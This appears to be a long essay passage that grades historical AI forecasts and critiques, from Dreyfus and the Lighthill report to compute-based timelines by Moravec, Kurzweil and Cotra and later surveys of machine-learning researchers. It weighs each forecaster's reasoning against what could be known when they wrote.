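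Dreyfus also grew more confident without new evidence. On page 64 he writes that the slowdown suggests the boundary of what computers can do "may be near". On the next page he allows that it may be near or far off, but on page 84 he writes that current difficulties suggest it "is near".

Dreyfus's most quoted remark is slightly milder in context. He asked what researchers could do now if intelligent machines had to be so different from digital computers, and answered, "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." He then recommended that people and digital computers work together in the short run, each doing what it was better at, with non-digital machines as a long-term goal. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the short-run recommendation and print "can be intelligent" instead of "will be intelligent", which makes him sound more absolute. Even in the full passage,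 he overreached by advising researchers against the direct approach when his argument covered only some of the programs they might write.

### Should readers in 1965 have believed him?

Armstrong and colleagues think readers had good grounds to doubt Dreyfus as an outsider, and add that philosophy, apart from logic, had contributed little to AI. They acknowledge that he seemed to know the research well and that much of what he said about human thinking was testable, but they don't consider these strong enough reasons to have sided with him.

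Muehlhauser expected to agree with Dreyfus's detractors because he doubted that a Heidegger specialist would have much to teach computer scientists. After reading the paper, he guesses that he would have found it quite compelling at the time, though he can imagine deciding that the experts must have spotted some subtle mistake, or never reading it at all.

The two verdicts suit different readers. Someone who had heard only that a philosopher had compared AI to alchemy could reasonably have trusted the computer scientists. But reputation is mainly useful when we can't check the argument, and much of Dreyfus's was easy to check. A research funder with a few days to spare could have looked up the chess results and asked a programmer how a machine would handle the box in the pen. Under the diligence standard, the funder should have accepted Dreyfus's account of the difficulties and rejected his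 claim about digital computers.

The AI researchers' replies would not have helped much. According to Brey, Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, but Muehlhauser found that the field hardly responded and that those who did often misrepresented the paper. Dreyfus was partly to blame, because he had accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while their chess program lost. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter called "Liars?" in which he asks whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

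A reader commenting on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of the Dreyfus analysis, raised a different objection, calling Dreyfus a stopped clock. In the reader's view, Dreyfus always answered "never", so there was nothing to learn from his being right in 1965. Similarly, if three quarters of the cases in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also got the reasons right.

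The objection would be serious if we had only a list of Dreyfus's answers. But his 1965 paper doesn't give the same answer for every task. It separates the tasks he thought computers could do from those he thought they could not. Still, one good paper isn't enough of a track record to justify trusting him on other subjects.

### Two findings that readers stretched

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under the US National Academy of Sciences, published the report that led the US government to stop funding machine translation. The committee found that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". This was a claim about the next few years, and it agreed with what leading researchers in the field were saying. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, had called the outlook for fully automatic,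 high-quality translation "grim".

Others went further. Lighthill (1973) cited the committee in the *Lighthill Report*, a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and thought the prospects poor for any translation program versatile enough to sell. In a comment published with the review, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham complained that most writers also dismissed the research as intellectually worthless. He agreed that machine translation had failed as a technology. But the people working on it had learned to state rules exactly and to combine grammar with meaning, and AI researchers later presented some of the same ideas as their own discoveries.

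Three years after ALPAC, Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things. A standard textbook example shows the kind of limit involved. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold $t$. We want it to fire when exactly one input is 1, which requires all of the following:

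$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The second and third conditions together mean that $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least as large as $t$, so the fourth condition cannot hold and no choice of weights will work.

A network with a middle layer solves the problem easily. One neuron detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a third fires when the first is on and the second is off. The proof therefore doesn't apply to networks with a middle layer, but many people took the book as a verdict on all neural networks. Funding for the research soon fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser cites.

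The readers had some excuse, because in 1969 there was no widely known way to train the middle layers of a network, and Minsky and Papert themselves suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere. But they presented this as an intuition that others should test. Their proofs deserve full marks whatever happened later, while the intuition should be graded separately and much lower. Anyone who treated the two as equally certain was reasoning badly, even though neural networks kept disappointing people for years.

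### Lighthill's three categories

By 1972 the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer, the DEC PDP-10. The Council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and warned that the result was only a "highly personal view". He sorted the field into three categories:

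- **A, advanced automation**, meant replacing people with machines for a practical purpose, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system**, meant using computer models to study how brains and minds work.
- **B, building robots**, was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. It included machines that coordinated a hand and a camera, and also programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table.

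Lighthill thought that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He found B far more discouraging. Since only B joined A to C, he doubted that AI was a single field.

Much of Lighthill's conclusion follows from his definitions. He assumed that B was worth doing mainly for what it contributed to A and C, so it could hardly have succeeded on its own terms. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex whose reply the Council published with the report, wanted B to stand for "basic" research into how any intelligent system could work. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared its robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight, not to link aircraft design with the study of birds.

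McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the same complaint, that the three categories left out what AI researchers were mainly trying to do. (He also put computer chess in category A, though Lighthill had discussed it under B.) But Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill. He knew of one general theorem about searching for solutions and doubted there were many more to find.

### The combinatorial explosion

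Lighthill blamed most of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possibilities that Minsky had described in 1961. With ten choices at every step, a computer ten times faster can look only one step further, so Lighthill concluded that better hardware would not solve the problem for general-purpose programs.

Lighthill thought programs could succeed only if people gave them a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. His best example of success was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Chess programs judged positions with a formula people had built from their own experience. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the machine contributed speed and reliability.

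McCarthy and Sutherland both answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that heuristics were meant to control it. Sutherland thought Lighthill's doubts about larger problems were almost "an act of faith", since nobody could know how far better heuristics would go. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the explosion makes general intelligence impossible, because the explosion defeats only blind search, and a program that learned its own shortcuts would not be searching blindly.

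But Sutherland admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy reported that most researchers wanted better ways of representing knowledge before they tried to make machines acquire it. So the two sides agreed in 1973 about what was missing and disagreed mainly about how discouraging that was.

### What Lighthill used and what he left out

Some of his evidence was strong. Machines recognised speech only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, and recognising handwriting looked "completely out of reach". He also quoted letters in which respected scientists suggested that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s, or that machines might surpass people by 2000, so the forecasts he attacked still had serious supporters. Many computer scientists in the 1972 survey had also expected a long wait, so his own view was not unusual.

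Lighthill was careful with the best evidence against him, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. He praised it in a long postscript, then asked whether the method would work on a larger subject. A large computer had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. His question was the right one to ask, despite Sutherland's reply that the program rested on ten years of category B research and that better programming languages were already on the way.

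Lighthill's reading of computer chess was less fair. He called it discouraging that the best programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur, such as a county club player. But Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. In seven years, programs had improved a good deal at a task where Dreyfus thought they had stalled. Lighthill compared them with chess masters and earlier promises, and did not consider how fast they were improving. He also ignored Arthur Samuel's learning program for checkers, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

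Michie wrote that Lighthill had not consulted McCarthy, Minsky or other leading Americans, and had listed their names only because he had read their work. The United States was then putting at least twenty times as much effort into AI as Britain. Lighthill's report refers to almost no specific papers, which makes its claims hard to check. It also includes a theory that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Lighthill called this highly uncertain, and Sutherland rightly answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on whether the work is good.

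One of Lighthill's comparisons is weaker than it looks. He noted that an automatic landing system, built with conventional engineering, already landed aircraft more safely than pilots did. McCarthy pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. A machine would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that it had to find by sight and that might have cows on it.

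The critics had interests of their own. Michie and McCarthy both ran AI laboratories, and Michie used his reply to ask for a PDP-10. McCarthy still conceded that too many researchers merely announced that a computer had done something new, without explaining how, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost. Sutherland thought much of the British research was about seven years behind that of the American laboratories.

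The Council published Lighthill's report together with four responses. In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and three opponents: Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Anyone deciding what to fund could therefore easily find both sides of the argument.

### What the report did to AI

Some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low confidence, to about 1973 and give Lighthill much of the blame. Russell and Norvig write that the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities on the basis of his report. An introduction to the report's online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted almost a decade.

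Historians disagree about how far the winter spread. Muehlhauser found that Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered its AI laboratory growing explosively. The damage seems to have been worst in Britain, though Lighthill did not advise the Council to stop funding AI altogether. He made no detailed recommendations about money and thought well of the prospects for A and C.

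Lighthill's forecast that category B would lose prestige and then funding is hard to score. His own report helped to bring this about in Britain, so the result is poor evidence that he had judged the research correctly.

### Grading Lighthill's forecasts

His near-term claims were well supported. He wrote that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start building programs that would teach a substantial subject in natural language. He also thought specialised programs containing detailed knowledge were the most likely to succeed. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in such programs, known as expert systems. One of them, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

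Lighthill predicted that over the next twenty-five years, to about 1997, AI would in effect split in two, with one part joining engineering and the other joining psychology and neurobiology. He also reported, with apparent approval, a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. That view was correct. The split happened only in part. Many researchers turned to specialised problems, but AI survived as a field, and general methods eventually came back.

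Lighthill deserves credit for refusing to speculate about the years after 2000, which he thought too uncertain to guide research decisions. People who cite him as having shown that general AI was impossible ignore that limit. His long-term reasoning was still weaker than his near-term reasoning, because it relied on his three categories and assumed that people would always have to supply the knowledge.

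### The same claims judged in 1985, 2014 and 2026

In 1985 expert systems were selling well and general intelligence seemed as far away as ever, so nearly all the sceptics looked right. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages understandably. In 2026 general-purpose language models easily interpret the sentence "The box was in the pen".

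| Claim | In 1985 | In 2014 | In 2026 | Reasoning when made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taube: Gödel's theorem rules out intelligent machines | Unrefuted | Unrefuted | Very hard to defend | **Poor.** Ignored the obvious reply |
| Dreyfus: ambiguity and context will cause serious trouble | Right | Right | Right for decades, until researchers found a way round | **Good.** Clear examples and a convincing explanation |
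| Dreyfus: everyday language needs non-digital machines | Plausible | Doubtful | False | **Poor.** Treated one way of programming as the only one |
| ALPAC: no general scientific translation in immediate prospect | Right | Right | Right | **Good.** Narrow and well supported |
| Readers of *Perceptrons*: neural networks are a dead end | Plausible | Looked wrong | False | **Poor.** The proofs covered only simple networks |
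| Lighthill: specialised programs will do best in the near term | Right | Right | Right | **Good.** Fitted the evidence from several areas |
| Lighthill: AI will split up by about 1997 | Looked likely | Partly right | Partly right | **Fair.** A real trend, but dependent on his categories |

The last column has only one grade per claim because the grade depends on what the sceptics could have known when they wrote. Neither the slow progress up to 1985 nor the later improvement in language models changes how strong Dreyfus's evidence was in 1965. A historian could still change a grade by learning more about the period, for example that Lighthill had spoken to the Americans after all.

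Someone judging by results in 1985 would have had little reason to prefer Dreyfus to Taube. Both had said that digital computers would not master human language, and no computer had. To choose between them, the judge would have had to read their arguments.

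## Forecasts built on trends in computing power

A judge has to read many pages of prose to tell Dreyfus's reasoning from Taube's. Other forecasters are easier to judge because they set out their reasoning as a calculation. They estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and how fast the available power is growing, then work out when there will be enough. A judge can compare each number with what people knew when the forecaster chose it, and can change one number at a time to see how far the date moves. The judge can also start before the forecast date, since a forecast for 2050 that assumed a growth rate from 2020 onwards may already be badly wrong about that rate in 2026.

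The danger is that a guess looks like a measurement in a spreadsheet. Hans Moravec in 1988, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Ajeya Cotra in 2020 all used versions of this method. All three were roughly right about computer hardware, and their weakest estimates were of other quantities.

### Moravec's supercomputer

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina, whose computations scientists understood in unusual detail, and estimated that the whole brain does about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, when he expected human-level AI. The hardware arrived at least as early as he predicted, in 2008 according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021).

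But a computer fast enough to run a mind is no use without the program. Developers now get such programs by training a network, which takes far more computing than running it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 operations. Moravec's supercomputer would have needed about 300 years to do that many.

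Yudkowsky explains the failure more generally by arguing that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could read the first off a graph, but he knew very little about the other two. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of the law could not work out the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

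Moravec therefore deserves a good mark for his reasoning about hardware but a poor one for his date. The date is harder to excuse than it might seem, because the Dartmouth organisers had written in 1955 that the major obstacle was writing the programs, and three decades of slow progress had given people little reason to think otherwise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, judges Moravec more favorably. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he calls Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, at least compared with the common view that it was nowhere close. His point about the outcome is fair, though he was measuring the forecast against his own guess of about 2060, but it doesn't supply the missing step in Moravec's argument.

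Forecasters using the same method reached very different dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec revised his forecast to 2040 in 1999, while Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s at around the same time. They were looking at much the same hardware trend, so the gap of more than a decade must come largely from how much computing power they thought a mind needs.

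### Kurzweil's model and his marks

Kurzweil is an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first batch gives him something that few AI forecasters have, a track record. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order and did as many as they could, at least ten. Together they produced 531 ratings:

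| Rating | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

That makes 42% true or weakly true, or about 48% if we leave out the ratings that nobody could classify. One volunteer rated all 172 statements and supplied almost a third of the total, but averaging the results by volunteer changed them by only about one percentage point. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, which was generous about dates. They judged content more strictly, because Armstrong and colleagues told them to ask whether a prediction would have helped someone making plans in 1999. A second assessment, on the website Youtopia, was harsher, with 41% rated false and another 16% weakly false, but it was less rigorous because it was neither blinded nor randomised.

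Whether 42% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicted only that computers would get faster could have scored 100%. Kurzweil was often much more specific. For instance, he predicted that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues call the score impressive for that reason, but admit it is very hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was.

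Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him far higher marks, 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). The totals differ because the assessors divided the predictions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in marks. He argued that even the predictions marked wrong "were not all wrong".

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than Kurzweil himself. He extended the exponential trends in computing and worked out what they would make possible, and this served him fairly well. His broader law, which puts biological evolution on the same curve as computers, fails their resiliency check. Kurzweil also thinks he was right nine times out of ten, which gives him little reason to change anything or learn from his mistakes, so he would get a poor mark for later revision, the last row of the grading sheet.

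We can't learn much from the score about his date for human-level AI either. The predictions for 2009 mostly tested whether he could foresee the uses of faster computers ten years ahead. His later date also depends on how much computing power a mind needs, which was also a problem for Moravec.

### How Cotra's model works

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to address that problem directly. She forecast *transformative AI* (TAI), roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. The calculation has five steps.

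1. **Estimate the running cost.** Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was about 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's. She assumed that a transformative system would need ten times more than the brain, to allow for the quality of the designs available in 2020.
2. **Estimate the size.** Existing networks did between 1 and 100 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) each time they produced an output. From speaking speeds and reaction times, she guessed that the system would need between 0.1 and 10 outputs a second. This led her to a central figure of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
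3. **Estimate the training cost.** A bigger network needs more training examples, and each example costs more if the system has to act for a long time before it learns how well it did.
4. **Weigh the anchors.** She repeated the estimate for six different anchors and gave each a probability.
5. **Find the date.** She forecast how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more people would spend on it and how far better algorithms would cut the amount needed. The date comes when somebody can afford the training.

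The formula for the third step, in the three cases based on present-day neural networks, is:

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations in training, $F$ is the number of operations per second from the first step, and $P$ is the number of parameters. The system needs $KP^{\alpha}$ examples, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of seconds that one example covers at human speed.

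Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A system that answers customer service calls could learn from examples a few minutes long at most, and probably much shorter, because it mostly has to learn to produce sensible English. But some human abilities may have benefited our ancestors only over years, and a transformative system might need those abilities too. A year contains about 32 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to several years changes the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

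| Anchor | Basis of comparison | Typical number of operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does while a child grows up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network learning from brief examples | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A neural network learning from longer examples | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
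| Long horizon | A neural network learning from examples that last years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' brains did while humans evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

The model gave a median of about 2052, with a 10% chance by about 2032 and a 75% chance by about 2085. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) rounds the median to 2050 and gives a chance of about 15% by 2036. These are dates by which somebody could afford to train the system. Building and deploying it might take longer, and another route might produce it sooner.

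### Checking the inputs six years later

Alexander compared Cotra's growth rates with later measurements by the research group Epoch AI. He found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. But Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

| Input | What Cotra assumed | What Alexander found |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | Rapid growth | Close to the mark |
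| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years | Close to the mark |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Added to growth |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Improves about 1.3-fold a year | Improved about 3-fold a year |
| Effective compute | Grows 3.6-fold a year | Grew 10.7-fold a year |

The forecasts in the first two rows are a considerable achievement, because in 2020 Cotra more or less foresaw the enormous data centres that companies went on to build. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, and hardware and the length of training runs together account for the other quarter, when the growth rates are multiplied and compared on a logarithmic scale.

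A simplified example shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is a little under 10^35, so take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time to cross the gap is:

$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

| Growth rates used | Effective compute each year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
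| Cotra's, but with algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected the trends to run into limits and gave some weight to anchors far above this one. Still, changing only the figure for algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years between the first and last rows.

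The effect is smaller in a more elaborate model. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. John Crox reached about 2030 only by also estimating that the systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which brought the goal closer. Alexander's summary attributes the whole change to the growth rates. Crox's rates are also different, at about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in the original, so none of these figures is exact, but they all shift the forecast earlier.

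The choice of horizon, which had worried Cotra most, introduced less error. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He adds that the differences between horizons hardly matter over twelve orders of magnitude, which isn't quite right. The short and long horizons in Cotra's table are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes almost thirteen years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year. The choice still added little error because she had given weight to horizons both shorter and longer than the middle one.

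*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, does not accept that as a defence. It imagines an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would wonder about the rest of the forecast. The reply mainly criticises the evolution anchor, because nematode worms account for over 90% of its total. Averaging had also caused concern before publication. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main concern, according to the summary in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was its "ecumenical" approach. The criticism is fair where the extreme anchors affect the median, but it is weaker against Karnofsky, who uses the evolution anchor mainly as an upper limit.

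### What Cotra could have known in 2020

Cotra warned her readers about the part of her model that contained the mistake. In a passage that Alexander reprints, she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months. Cotra knew of an older study of six fields but chose not to examine it in detail, relying on a colleague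 who thought it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, which was slower than most of this evidence suggested. She chose a slower rate because researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI, as they can at a narrow test such as matching AlexNet. She said readers might well want to adjust the figure in either direction.

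A threefold improvement each year means a halving time of less than eight months. Nothing in Cotra's evidence was that fast, so she could not have looked up the right number. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the example above would have given 18 years instead of 22, still well short of the right correction. Judged on the number alone, her guess was reasonable given the thin evidence.

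But she gave too little weight to reasons to expect faster progress. Matching AlexNet in 2019 meant repeating an old achievement with less computing power, so the measurement left out algorithms that let people do something new. Hernandez and Brown themselves thought new capabilities were probably the larger part of progress. Alexander reports later research in which the measured speed of progress varied about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. AlexNet's task had become easy, while the developers of the most advanced systems were working on hard ones.

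Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments had grown by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. That is about fourteenfold a year, faster than the growth that followed. Cotra had good reason not to extend this trend indefinitely, because much of the growth came from rising budgets. AI Impacts had calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that if the growth in computing continued, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five or six years. Even so, a range from her own rate of 3.6-fold a year to the recent rate of fourteenfold would have included the rate that Epoch AI later measured.

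Cotra's estimates of the computation needed with 2020 algorithms ranged over more than twenty orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes, but she used one fixed value per anchor for the speed of algorithmic progress. Ranges were practical at the time. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, which drew on OpenAI's work on algorithms, extended the same trends from 2020 to 2030 and gave a lower and an upper bound for each.

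The fixed values made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters in early 2026 expected. Even if transformative AI did arrive that early, its arrival would be weaker evidence of overconfidence than the audit, which shows why the model gave early dates so little probability. Under the diligence standard, Cotra did well in structuring the model and saying where it was weak, but poorly in leaving that weakness out of the probabilities. It also counts in her favour that by 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.

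### Which critics were right

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was flawed. He argued that engineers use computation so differently from brains or evolution that we cannot predict when AI will arrive from the amount of computation either one used. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to find a new approach before Cotra's route became affordable. He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always forecast AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits that rule suspiciously well.

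Karnofsky replied that computation, unlike electrical power, had earned its place in the forecast. AI systems kept improving as people used more of it, and they had begun to recognise images and speech as their computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He found that Platt's law fits past forecasts only loosely, and pointed out that his own median was forty years away. (The two men were also arguing about Open Philanthropy's judgement, which is a separate matter.)

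Karnofsky's main answer was that Cotra's estimate works as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Once people can afford one expensive route to it, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. An early arrival would not contradict an upper bound, so the audit does not undermine this defence. But treating the forecast as an upper bound makes it less informative, and Cotra did not present it only as a bound. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she calls her probabilities "a rough central estimate", which an early arrival could show to be too late.

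Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late, but his reasons have proved less accurate. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since improved descendants of that design well beyond that point, although they have also changed how they train them. He was right that progress in algorithms was one of the things Moravec could not measure. He also allowed that AI might come soon by a route researchers already knew, in which case Cotra would still be wrong. So Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's overall argument for earlier dates was basically sound, even though the new approach he expected has not appeared.

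*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes that last point. It counts test-time compute, the computation a system does while working on an answer, as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Test-time compute may have been a large part of recent progress, but Cotra's growth rates would be too low even without it, because they measure training. The reply also says that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and declares Yudkowsky the winner. His result is more mixed if he is judged by his reasoning.

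The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault, though mostly in passing. He noticed that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". He deserves full credit for that remark, which needed no information from after 2020. The comment on Cotra's draft made a similar point about how she had divided her time. Her hardware forecasts were fairly good, so the problem turned out not to be Nostalgebraist's main complaint, that her model merely restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue.

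Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, was right for the reasons he put at the centre of his case. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he reran Cotra's model with algorithms doubling in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and objected that she had used fixed values instead of ranges that change over time. His median was about 2036. He had two more years of data than Cotra, so his better number deserves less credit than his objection to the fixed values, which anyone could have made in 2020.

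He still underestimated algorithmic progress, since even his aggressive version had efficiency doubling no faster than once a year, when the measured rate was about once every seven or eight months. His date was earlier in large part because of other changes, such as assuming that the system would need about thirty times less computing power to run than Cotra had thought. In December 2023 he added a note saying that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

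## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Cotra published her reasoning along with her dates, so her critics could look for the assumption that had gone wrong. Expert surveys give a judge much less evidence, because they collect a number from each of several hundred people but rarely the reasoning behind it. Forecasting tournaments sometimes collect written reasons as well, and many of their questions have answers within a few years.

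In 1972 Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh AI group, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They estimated when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The twenty years ended in 1992 and the fifty in 2022, so the 42% who expected a longer wait were right. But we can't tell which of them had thought hard about the combinatorial explosion, say, and which had simply believed Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem. The survey doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, so someone who was 55% sure of a long wait gave the same answer as someone who was certain. We would have to leave almost every row of the grading sheet blank. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert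 survey on the question until 2005.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Later surveys were much larger and asked for probabilities. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors replied. They estimated when the world would have *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without human help, do any task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper.

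Three later surveys asked similar questions:

| Survey | Number of researchers | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Thousands | 2047 |

The 2019 survey used a slightly easier definition, under which machines only had to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the survey, treats the similar dates in 2016 and 2019 as a sign that opinion was stable. But the survey also questioned people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so a steady average can hide large changes in respondents' forecasts.

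*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, but the results don't show whether respondents had reconsidered their reasons or were just impressed.

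The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for a high school class. Some of these have already happened, so a judge can check the forecasts. Alexander checked the 2016 answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was amazed by the results. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

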